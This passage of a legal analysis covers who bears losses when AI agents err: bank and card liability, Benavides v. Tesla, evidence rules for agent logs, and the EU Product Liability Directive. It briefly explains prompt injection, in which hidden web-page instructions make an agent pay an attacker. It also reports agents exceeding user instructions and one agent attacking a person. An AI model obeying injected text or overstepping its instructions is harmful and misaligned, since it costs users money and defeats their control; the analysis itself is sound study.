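Suppose a criminal steals the login from the agent's provider and sends the $2,000 to their own account. The user gave the login to the provider, not to the criminal, so the transfer is unauthorized and a prompt report limits the user's loss to $50. The result is the same if a fake agent tricks the user into handing over the password. The CFPB explained in FAQs published in 2021 that a consumer who shares access because of fraud has not "furnished" it in the sense of the exception.

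Any term that made the customer pay for the whole theft would therefore exceed the Act's limit by $1,950, and the ban on waivers would make the term unenforceable for that excess. The reported terms on hacked agents conflict most clearly with federal law on this point.

Prompt injection is a subtler attack and harder to classify. An attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a moving company's web page, and the agent follows them. The criminal never obtains the password. The user would argue that the criminal initiated the transfer through the agent, and the bank would argue that the agent used access the user had given it and made a bad decision. The user seems to have the better argument, because nobody would call a payment authorized if a thief had dictated it to a human assistant at gunpoint. But the assistant would know about the robbery, while an agent's activity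 log might show only that it read a web page and then paid.

Customers have weaker protection for wire transfers. These generally fall outside the Act and under state commercial law, which can hold a customer to a fraudulent order if the bank accepted it in good faith after a commercially reasonable security check. Under Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers*, customers agree that the bank's check is commercially reasonable and that they are bound by any request that passes it. New York's attorney general has sued Citi, arguing that the Act does cover part of an online wire transfer. If the criminal in the example used a wire, the user could lose the entire $2,000.

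### The same payment by credit card

Credit cards fall under a different law, the Truth in Lending Act. It caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50, without the later tiers, and the issuer has to prove the use was authorized. When a thief has only the card number, as in most online fraud, the issuer generally cannot charge the cardholder even the $50.

The Act treats a use as authorized if the person had actual, implied or apparent authority. It has no exception for people to whom the cardholder furnished the card, but some courts have used this rule to reach a similar result. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), an Alabama case, a cardholder lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300, and the court held the cardholder liable for the charges.

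A user who stored a credit card with the agent for buying groceries could face the same argument if the agent charged the $2,000 deposit to it. But the user would have more ways to contest the charge, even if it counted as authorized. They can dispute a charge for services that the seller did not deliver as agreed, and need not pay the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. They can sometimes also raise against the issuer a complaint they have against the seller, subject to limits on where the purchase took place and how much is still unpaid. The user may recover everything if the moving company never turns up, but these rights do not help if the company is ready to do the job, because the complaint is then about the agent.

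| What happened to the $2,000 | Most the user loses: checking account | Most the user loses: credit card |
|---|---|---|
| The payment counts as unauthorized and the user reports it within two business days | $50 | $50 |
| The payment counts as authorized | $2,000 | $2,000, less anything recovered because the seller did not deliver |
| A criminal steals the login or card number | $50 | $50, and usually nothing online |

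A checking account user also enters the dispute with the money already gone, whereas a credit card user has not yet paid the disputed amount. For some transfers within the United States, Citibank promises an answer within ten business days, or up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money. Answers can take longer for new accounts.

### What an intent record could change

The instruction "compare prices from three movers" shows that the agent had no actual authority to pay anyone. That would be decisive if actual authority were the only question, but the exception for furnished access can make the lack of authority irrelevant. The record would then be more useful in a claim against the agent's provider, who cannot rely on the exception.

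An approval can have a larger effect. If the agent had asked "Send $2,000 to the moving company?" and the user had clicked "allow", the agent would have had actual authority for the payment. That one inattentive click could raise the user's loss from $50, the best case without the approval, to $2,000. The rule that carelessness does not matter would not help, because it limits liability only for unauthorized transfers.

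The bank may never see the user's instruction, because the conversation is in the agent provider's files. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference in November, notes that a bank may know what a shopping agent spent without knowing what the shopper authorized. Regulation E lets a bank limit its investigation to its own records when a transfer goes to someone with whom the bank has no agreement, so the bank often has no duty to ask the provider for the conversation. A user who wants the bank to consider the instruction should save a copy and send it with the complaint.

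Doing so is risky because the conversation that contains the instruction to compare prices may also show the user typing in the bank password, which is the best evidence the bank could have that the user furnished access.

Records the bank itself holds are likely to matter more. If a user connects an agent through open banking with permission only to read balances, the consent screen shows that the user did not give it a way to make transfers. If a payment went through on that connection anyway, the exception would be hard to apply. A bank that received a signed mandate with a $300 limit and paid out $2,000 would also struggle to show that its customer had authorized the payment.

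Giving the bank a record does not always protect the customer, though. Martin testified that he had written to American Express asking it not to let his charges exceed $1,000, and he still lost. Telling the bank that a person may no longer make transfers has a much clearer effect. Under Regulation E, that person's later transfers then fall outside the exception. Telling the agent to stop is not enough, even if the provider logs the exact time of the instruction. The user has to tell the bank, and should also change the password.

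### Who should bear the loss

Banks argue that they did not choose the agent, cannot test it and have no contract with its provider. If every unwanted payment counted as unauthorized, a bank would owe the user in the example $1,950 for an error in someone else's software. It would also struggle to tell an agent's mistake from a customer's change of mind. According to Albu, JPMorgan has warned of thousands of "rogue agents", and Bank of America believes a human should approve money leaving an account. These concerns are reasonable, particularly when customers share passwords that let an agent do far more than the task requires.

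Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Agents could move idle cash from American checking accounts, which pay an average of 0.1%, to accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that paying 3% on the non-interest-bearing deposits at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. JPMorgan is building its own tool for moving customers' spare cash. If a bank's own tool sent the wrong amount, the bank would find it much harder to blame the customer.

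The consumer-protection case starts from the burden of proof, which Congress put on banks because they design the security checks and keep the records, while customers can hardly prove that they did not authorize a payment. Banks can also delay an unusual payment or call the customer before releasing it. A term that tells customers they must pay for losses caused by a hacked agent may do harm even if no court would enforce it, because customers who believe it may never file a claim.

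The CFPB once took a similar view of unenforceable terms, warning in a 2024 circular that a company may deceive consumers just by including a waiver that the law forbids. It withdrew the circular in 2025 along with dozens of other guidance documents. The bureau does not appear to have published a position on AI agents and Regulation E. Its commentary on people who exceed their authority favors the banks, but its answers on fraud favor customers whose agents are hacked.

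In September, state attorneys general urged Congress to act on AI in finance after federal banking agencies left agents out of their guidance, as Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Albu reports that regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions in October, and that officials thought the law might need clarifying on how customers authorize agents and who is liable. By 7 December, regulators were reportedly examining whether the banks' liability policies are unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026). Financial services lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect litigation.

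At the November conference, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reports. There are good reasons for this. The provider can add a confirmation step or remove the agent's ability to pay, and it holds the conversation that would show whether the agent disobeyed. A provider liable for such errors would also have a reason to produce that conversation when it showed that the user had approved the payment.

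Regulation E, however, mostly governs the relationship between a customer and the bank that holds the account. It can apply to another company that issues its own means of access to the account without an agreement with the bank, and a consumer might argue that some AI payment services do this. It is less likely to apply to an agent that only types in the customer's password. Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers, according to PYMNTS, and such contracts could have the bank refund the customer first and then recover the money from the provider. In the moving example, the user would lose at most $50, and the bank and the provider would use the instruction in the provider's files to settle who bears the other $1,950.

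## Benavides v. Tesla and the user who agreed to pay attention

When a machine injures someone, an American jury can divide the loss between the machine's maker and its user, and a record of the user's conduct can shift millions of dollars from one to the other. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla liable for about $243 million over a fatal crash, even though the driver had admitted that he wasn't watching the road.

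*Benavides v. Tesla* concerns driver assistance, not a language-model agent. Tesla's Autopilot kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed. It did not interpret requests or choose its own tools, and the driver was supposed to supervise it at all times. Still, Tesla defended itself with the kind of evidence an agent's developer would use. The driver had agreed to supervise the system, and the car's records showed that he had often failed to do so.

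### The crash and what the car detected

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home to Key Largo from his office in Boca Raton. On Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with little lighting, Autopilot's cruise control held the car to 45 miles per hour until McGee pressed the accelerator and took it to 62. During a call with an airline, he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

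McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), data from the car showed that it had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe while McGee was reaching for his phone. The car sounded no alarm and did not brake. About a minute before the impact, the dashboard had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the collision. The two sides never agreed on whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the emergency brake.

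### What McGee had accepted

Tesla said that McGee had to accept the limits of Autosteer, the lane-keeping feature, on the touchscreen before first using it. Each time he switched it on, the car displayed a message to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The owner's manual, also on the touchscreen, restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver. McGee testified that he never read the manual but knew that the car was not self-driving and that noticing stop signs was his job.

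Few intent records will come with testimony that clear. But when Judge Beth Bloom decided before trial whether the claims could go to a jury, she separated McGee's responsibility from his understanding of the risk. McGee had described Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car. She reasoned that he could have seen himself as a captain responsible for the voyage and still trusted his copilot to step in.

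The car had also recorded 23 "strikeouts" in the three months McGee owned it. A strikeout disabled Autopilot after the driver ignored repeated alarms, but he could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. On the day of the crash, McGee had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from a second.

| Record | How it helped Tesla | How it hurt Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance on the touchscreen | McGee had agreed to supervise | The messages did not mention injury or death |
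| Owner's manual | It restricted Autosteer to highways | Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere |
| 23 strikeouts | McGee kept ignoring alarms | Tesla had recorded the pattern and let him continue |
| Data from the crash | McGee had overridden the cruise control | The car had detected the Tahoe and sounded no alarm |

### Design defect and foreseeable misuse

In a strict liability claim, the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Florida courts use two tests for defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in any other reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and that the product was not reasonably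 safe without it.

Neither test depends on what a particular user agreed to. The plaintiffs proposed several alternative designs. According to Fortune (2025), they argued that Tesla should have "geofenced" Autopilot to work only on the large roads it was designed for. They said General Motors already did this with its Super Cruise system, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, had recommended such limits in 2017. One of their experts, Alan Moore, also suggested disabling Autosteer for a week after three strikeouts.

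Tesla replied that industry guidance left drivers to decide when to use such a system. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) added that no car in the world could have prevented this crash in 2019. Its expert had tested other vehicles at night, at about McGee's speed, against the side of a parked Tahoe. Bloom let the jury hear about those tests but excluded daytime tests at 25 miles per hour because they were too unlike the crash.

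The longer lockout seems the hardest of these proposals for Tesla to answer, because it needed no better sensors. The car could already identify an inattentive driver and lock him out, but McGee could undo the lockout in moments. Causation was the weak point, because Moore and the plaintiffs' other expert, Mary Cummings, both conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone and crashed without Autopilot. Bloom held that the plaintiffs needed evidence that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor, and that they could meet this standard without ruling out such a crash. She found the experts' opinion that Autopilot had made McGee complacent sufficient to go to a jury.

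A user's record matters most on the question of misuse. A maker has to allow for carelessness it can foresee, though it does not have to build a foolproof product. The user's negligence normally relieves the maker of liability only if it was the sole cause of the harm or too extraordinary to foresee. After McGee's 23 strikeouts, Tesla would have had difficulty arguing that his inattention was too extraordinary to foresee.

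An agent's developer could face the same difficulty. Suppose the agent's log shows that a user approved 40 file transfers in a row, each within a second. The log is good evidence that the user was careless, but it also gave the developer notice that the approval prompts had stopped working for this user. A jury may want to know why the agent kept showing the same prompt.

OpenAI relies on a user's conduct in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of Adam Raine filed in San Francisco in August 2025. Adam, who was 16, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In its answer that November, OpenAI blamed misuse. It cited terms that required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited users from bypassing its safeguards, and said ChatGPT had told Adam more than 100 times to seek help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for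 using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act. The case appears to be still pending. The terms look like the weaker part of the defense, because California lets minors cancel most contracts. The referrals resemble McGee's strikeouts, because they could show either that Adam ignored good advice or that the system repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation.

### Failure to warn and the unread manual

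A product can also be defective because its warnings are inadequate. A maker has no duty to warn of a danger that is obvious or that the user already knows about, and Tesla argued that every driver knows to watch the road. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which a jury could find less obvious given the product's name and Elon Musk's claims that it was safer than a human driver. In Tesla's own surveys, a significant number of consumers thought the name meant the car could drive itself.

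She also held that the touchscreen messages were closer to instructions than warnings, because they told the driver what to do without mentioning what might happen otherwise. The approval card for the passport upload in the Lisbon example had the same flaw.

The manual did mention serious injury and death, but McGee had not read it. In Florida, a user's failure to read a warning normally defeats a claim about its wording, because better wording would not have reached the user either. An exception applies if the maker is to blame for that failure. Cummings testified that the manual was hard to get at on the touchscreen, so Bloom left the issue to the jury.

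Proof that a user never reads warnings can therefore support a developer's claim that a better warning would have made no difference, but it undermines any claim that the user knowingly accepted the risk. A developer that wants to make both arguments has to be careful with its click data.

### How 33% became $243 million

The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. McGee was not a defendant because he had settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum. Florida juries can assign fault to someone outside the lawsuit, and each defendant then pays only its own share of the compensatory damages, the money meant to make up for the harm. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) lists compensatory damages of $59 million for Benavides Leon's death and $70 million for Angulo's injuries.

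| | Full damages | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's death | $59 million | $19.47 million | $39.53 million |
| Angulo's injuries | $70 million | $23.10 million | $46.90 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.57 million | $86.43 million |

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which Florida does not reduce for someone else's fault, bringing Tesla's total to $242.57 million. As Reuters (2025) noted, McGee will not pay the $86.43 million, so the victims bear that loss, apart from whatever he paid in the settlement. A state that holds every wrongdoer liable for the full amount could have made Tesla pay it and left the company to pursue McGee.

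Each percentage point of fault shifted from Tesla to McGee would have saved Tesla $1.29 million in compensatory damages. The punitive damages may also depend on the split. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages, and Tesla argues that this means three times its own share of the compensatory damages. That would cap them at $127.71 million, and each point shifted would lower the cap by another $3.87 million. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive damages to an amount equal to its share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the total it owes to $85.14 million.

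If the user is suing, the percentages can matter even more. Suppose McGee had suffered $3 million of injuries himself, sued Tesla and been assigned the same 67% of the fault. Under the law in force in 2019, he would have recovered $990,000. Since Florida changed the rule in 2023, a claimant who bears more than half the fault for their own injury generally recovers nothing. Under the new rule, a user would generally lose the whole claim if evidence from a log raised their share of the fault from 50% to 51%.

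Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* says Tesla reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial. After the verdict, Tesla asked Bloom to overturn it or order a new trial. She refused in a decision made public on 20 February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

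Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August. In July the Chamber and allied groups had filed a brief opposing what they see as a new duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also supported Tesla. The attorneys general asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times compensatory damages, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. Three times the full $129 million in compensatory damages exceeds the $200 million punitive award, so this limit would reduce the award only if the court counted Tesla's share alone.

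Tesla's best argument on appeal may be that almost any safety feature will make a few drivers more reckless, so a company that fears huge verdicts may leave such features out. This concern is fair for automatic braking but less persuasive for a lockout that a driver could cancel by shifting gears.

### Why the driver's consent did not bind the victims

Benavides Leon and Angulo had never accepted anything on McGee's touchscreen. A contract binds only the people who make it, and a person who accepts a risk gives up at most their own claim. Florida's Supreme Court extended strict liability to bystanders in *West v. Caterpillar* (1976), so the victims did not need to have bought or used the car. They had waived nothing, so the limits on contractual waivers never came up.

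In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. *Benavides* was the first such trial with a victim outside the car, which may help explain its result. Blaming the driver is less satisfying to a jury when that would leave an innocent person with nothing.

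The driver's conduct still reduced the compensatory damages the victims could collect from Tesla by about two thirds. It could also have defeated their claim about warnings, because a warning protects a bystander only if the user reads it and acts on it. In *Lopez v. Southern Coatings* (1991), a Florida woman blamed a paint manufacturer for breathing problems that began when painters were working at her workplace. The court held that an inadequate label could not have caused her injury, because the painters had not read it.

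Because the plaintiffs were strangers to the transaction, Tesla's instructions to McGee did not bind them, but they also could not sue over its promises to him. Bloom dismissed their claim that Tesla had misrepresented what Autopilot could do because they had never heard or relied on Tesla's statements.

The colleague in the Lisbon example would be in a similar position. The user's click on "Allow once" would not waive the colleague's claim against the developer, but a jury could assign the user, say, 40% of the fault for sending someone else's passport without looking. If the loss were $10,000, a Florida court would order the developer to pay $6,000, and the colleague would have to recover the other $4,000 from the user.

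### Is an agent a product, and does lost money count?

The parties in *Benavides* did not have to argue about whether a car is a product. An agent that runs on a company's servers is a harder case, because American product liability law developed around physical goods and leaves services to negligence law. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing whether defendants should await trial in jail was not a product under New Jersey law. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), where two mushroom pickers needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia, the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though it suggested that software might be.

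Recent courts have tended to assess a product's features separately. The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let the product claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned ideas or expression. An agent that uploads a passport without asking fits the first category fairly well, since the complaint is about its permissions rather than anything it wrote. Bad advice from an agent is closer to the mushroom guide in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, where the court held that product liability did not cover the book's ideas and expression.

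Even if an agent is a product, it may be unclear what kind of defect it has. The *Benavides* plaintiffs argued that mistakes in AI software could count as manufacturing defects, which would have meant they didn't have to propose a better design. Bloom disagreed because a manufacturing defect is one unit's departure from the intended design, such as a cracked axle. The plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's Autopilot differed from any other. Users of an agent normally all get the same software too, although it can behave differently from one run to the next.

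Most mistakes by AI agents cost money but injure nobody, so the economic loss rule usually blocks a product liability claim. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case about defective ship turbines, the US Supreme Court justified the rule by reasoning that a buyer disappointed in a product can protect themselves through the contract, by bargaining for a warranty or a lower price.

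That reasoning doesn't fit the colleague, who had no contract with anyone. Courts often deny strangers' claims for financial loss anyway, because they fear unlimited liability. When a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, the California Supreme Court held in 2019 that local businesses could not recover their lost income. The colleague is easier to distinguish from other strangers because the agent sent only the colleague's passport, and some courts make exceptions for such a specific and foreseeable victim. Damage to other property is also recoverable, but courts have not settled whether a deleted database counts as property for this purpose.

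Calling an agent a product therefore has a drawback for the person suing. It allows a claim without proof of carelessness, but it also triggers the economic loss rule, which generally bars tort claims for purely financial loss. In *Tiara Condominium v. Marsh & McLennan* (2013), Florida's Supreme Court limited that rule to product liability. Someone in Florida who has lost only money may therefore do better by calling the agent a service and proving negligence, if the claim is for more than breach of contract.

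Either way, the claimant will usually need an expert. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed a lawsuit by a woman who said a faulty Tesla touchscreen had made her lose control of the car. She had no expert witness, and the court held that claims about complex software require one (Insurance Journal, 2026). For someone who lost $380 on a flight, an expert would cost far more than the claim is worth.

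### The crash data that Tesla said it did not have

Tesla could prove much of McGee's fault from his own words on the day of the crash. The plaintiffs needed data from the car, which took them years to get.

After a serious crash, a Tesla's computer compiles a "snapshot" of data from its driver-assistance system and sends it to the company. Tesla can turn this into a video showing what the car detected and what it tried to do. The plaintiffs started asking for the snapshot in May 2023. According to the court's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla searched its index, found no snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the snapshot and found that Tesla had received it after the crash and had held it ever since.

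The plaintiffs used the data to argue that the car's radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away. At 62 miles per hour a car covers about 91 feet a second, so an alarm at that distance would have given McGee nearly four seconds' warning. Without the snapshot, the jury would have known much less about what the car had detected than about what the driver missed.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to destroy it. They asked Bloom to enter judgment against the company, or at least to treat the defect as proven. She found Tesla negligent but was not persuaded that it had acted deliberately. The plaintiffs also had the data in time for trial. She ordered Tesla to pay their costs of obtaining and analyzing the data. The jury still heard about the dispute, and Tesla complains that this let the plaintiffs' lawyers tell a false story about a cover-up.

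The outcome would have been different if the data had been permanently lost. In American litigation, a party must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Under federal Rule 37(e), if it fails to take reasonable steps and loses electronic data that can't be replaced, the court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. But a judge may tell jurors to presume that the data was unfavorable only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of it. In *Incardone v. Royal Caribbean Cruises Ltd* (2019), also in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the plaintiffs had to argue that the cruise line had this intent when security footage and data from the ship's equivalent of a black box went missing. Yao's proposed adverse inference for missing agent logs would therefore be hard to obtain in federal court if the developer had merely been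 careless.

A developer that routinely deletes conversations after 30 days may not be careless in doing so if nobody has complained by then. A user who suffers a loss should therefore write to the developer quickly, describe the incident and ask it to keep the logs. Courts can also order preservation. In 2025 a federal magistrate judge made OpenAI retain ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because the *New York Times* wanted them as evidence in its copyright lawsuit. The order covered the chats of people uninvolved in the case. The court ended the general requirement that autumn.

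Records help a claimant only if the claimant can get them. Electrek reports that a judge in another wrongful death lawsuit against Tesla found that the company had failed to produce thousands of pages of reports it possessed. The judge also found that Tesla's lawyers had delivered about 123,000 pages of "virtually useless" documents four days before a sanctions hearing. European disclosure rules approach this problem differently.

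Complete data can also clear a manufacturer. After a Texas crash that killed a 76-year-old woman in her home, the NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. McGee, the driver in *Benavides*, pressed the accelerator no more than 20%, and both sides accepted that Autopilot stayed at least partly engaged.

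### Proving that a log is accurate

Before a jury sees a log, the party offering it must authenticate it by producing enough evidence that it is what the party claims. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 902, a qualified person can certify in writing that a system produces accurate results, or that a copy has the same hash as the original, and then usually doesn't have to testify. The other side gets notice and can object. A matching hash does not show whether the agent recorded the right file name in the original log.

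The hearsay rule, which keeps out many statements made outside court, is less of an obstacle. An instruction such as "Book the cheapest flight" is generally not hearsay, because it asserts nothing that could be true or false. Courts also tend to hold that output a machine generates by itself is not hearsay, because no person made the statement. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit applied this reasoning to a map marker that Google Earth had placed automatically. The reasoning is sensible for coordinates but more worrying for an agent's log entry that reads "user confirmed the upload", which may be the language model's own mistaken summary, and nobody can cross-examine the model about it.

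The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules published a possible answer for comment in August 2025. Its proposed Rule 707 would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to the reliability standard for expert testimony. A court could then ask how often the agent's summaries are wrong before letting a jury rely on one.

The British Post Office scandal is the best-known example of courts trusting an operator's records too readily. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches because Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, showed money missing. For most of that time, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The accused could rarely produce any, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs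 could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024. A user would have much the same problem if a developer produced a log of an approval the user didn't remember. To challenge the log, the user would need the system's error reports, access records and records of software changes.

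## The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a directive from 1985. It makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by their defective products even if they were not careless. It also defines software as a product, which settles whether an AI agent is one, a question American claimants still have to argue about.

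Member states must change their own laws to implement the directive by 9 December 2026. The new rules cover products placed on the market or first put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products launched on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. The European Union corrected the error in May 2026.

An agent launched earlier stays under the 1985 rules unless a software update substantially modifies it, in which case the law treats the modified version as newly placed on the market. An update that let a writing assistant control household appliances would probably count as a substantial modification, provided the developer had not foreseen the change in its first risk assessment.

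### Who counts as the manufacturer

The directive treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer, whether the system runs on the user's computer or in the cloud. A company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer. If a deployer builds an agent on another company's model and a defect in the model causes the harm, both companies can be liable, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. When the manufacturer is based outside the EU, its importer or authorized representative in the EU can be liable too.

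The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. The exemption could protect volunteers who publish an agent like the one that attacked Shambaugh, but not a company that builds their code into a paid service. Supplying software in exchange for personal data generally counts as commercial activity.

The directive does not list users among the liable parties, so anyone seeking compensation from an agent's user has to rely on other national law.

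### What makes an agent defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the directive's explanatory recitals, courts should ask what the public at large may expect, not what a particular person expected. A user's acceptance of an agent's flaws therefore does not lower the standard.

Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, such as mistakes from a lack of concentration. This weakens the argument that a user should have read an approval prompt more carefully. Anthropic found that only 13.6% of its testers rejected a dangerous command, which would be useful evidence that inattentive approval is foreseeable. Warnings are relevant to what people may expect, but they cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

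An agent's unpredictability does not excuse its developer either. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes. Yao proposed a similar result for autonomous drift.

### Which losses count

Article 6 covers death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. Purely financial loss and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability on their own.

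| What the agent does | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Books flights for the wrong weekend | No | The loss is purely financial |
| Sends a colleague's passport to a site that leaks it | No | A data leak does not destroy or corrupt data |
| Deletes a company's customer database | No | The data are professional |
| Deletes family photos that have no backup | Yes | The data are private, and recovering them costs money |
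| Orders a sauce that puts an allergic user in hospital | Yes | The user is injured |

The exclusion for professional use is stricter for data than for physical property. The directive covers damage an agent does to a laptop used for both work and leisure, but not the agent's deletion of a file used for both.

Financial losses that follow from a covered harm count, so the allergic user could claim lost wages. But a mistaken purchase that only costs money falls outside the directive, even if the agent is clearly defective. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article prompted by JPMorgan's decision to leave customers with the losses their agents cause, makes the same distinction for companies that sell agents under their own brand. Most payment mandates will therefore have little relevance to claims under the directive. The user in the vacation example would have to rely on contract or other national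 law, and the colleague in the Lisbon example would have to rely on data protection law, which the directive leaves intact.

### Getting the records from the developer

A claimant who has gone to court and presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible can use Article 9 to obtain relevant evidence the defendant holds. In a case about an AI agent, this could include the user's instructions, the approval prompt as the user saw it, the activity log and safety test results. The court can require the defendant to present complex material in an understandable form. According to the recitals, the defendant may also have to compile new documents from the material it has.

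Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts must be able to protect trade secrets. The developer can also use Article 9 to request evidence from the claimant. If the agent ran on a home computer, the claimant may hold the only complete log, including approvals they would rather not disclose.

The largest gap concerns records deleted before the claimant sues. Article 9 requires disclosure only of evidence "at the defendant's disposal" and sets no minimum storage period. A claimant generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, so a developer that deletes conversations after 30 days may have nothing left to disclose.

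### When a court presumes a defect

The claimant normally has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Under Article 10, a court must presume a defect in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires.
- The product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

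The first presumption does not require that the developer meant to hide anything, so it is easier to obtain than the adverse inference for lost data in American federal courts. It is less clear whether the presumption applies to a log that the developer routinely deleted before anyone complained, because the developer no longer had that log at its disposal.

The user's instruction could help establish an obvious malfunction. If the user typed "turn the heater off" and the activity log shows that the agent turned it to maximum, the claimant should not need an expert to explain how the model works. A vague instruction such as "keep the house comfortable" would be much less helpful.

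A court must also presume the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If proving the defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of the complexity that can cause this difficulty, and add that a claimant should not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult.

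The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. A developer could use an intent record to show, for example, that the user deliberately requested the setting that caused the harm. The record would be more persuasive with an activity log showing that the agent applied exactly that setting.

### Logging duties under the AI Act

Selling a product without the logging functions the law requires is one way to violate a mandatory safety requirement. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

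These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, as Shaping Tomorrow's *The Liability Handover* (2026) notes. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Enforcement of other parts of the act began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

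Most personal agents will probably never be subject to these logging duties, because booking travel and shopping are not on the high-risk list. Even for a high-risk system, a log kept for six months could be deleted long before the three-year period for bringing a claim ends. The duty also concerns events in the system's operation, so a compliant log could contain little about what the user understood when approving a step.

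### Industry's objection and the reply

The directive increases companies' risk of being sued. Shaping Tomorrow expects this to affect every firm that sells digital products in Europe, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* calls the presumptions on the burden of proof "claimant-friendly". The "excessive difficulties" standard is vague, and almost any claim about a large language model could meet it. A developer might then have to prove that its agent was safe, which can be very hard for software that behaves differently from one run to the next.

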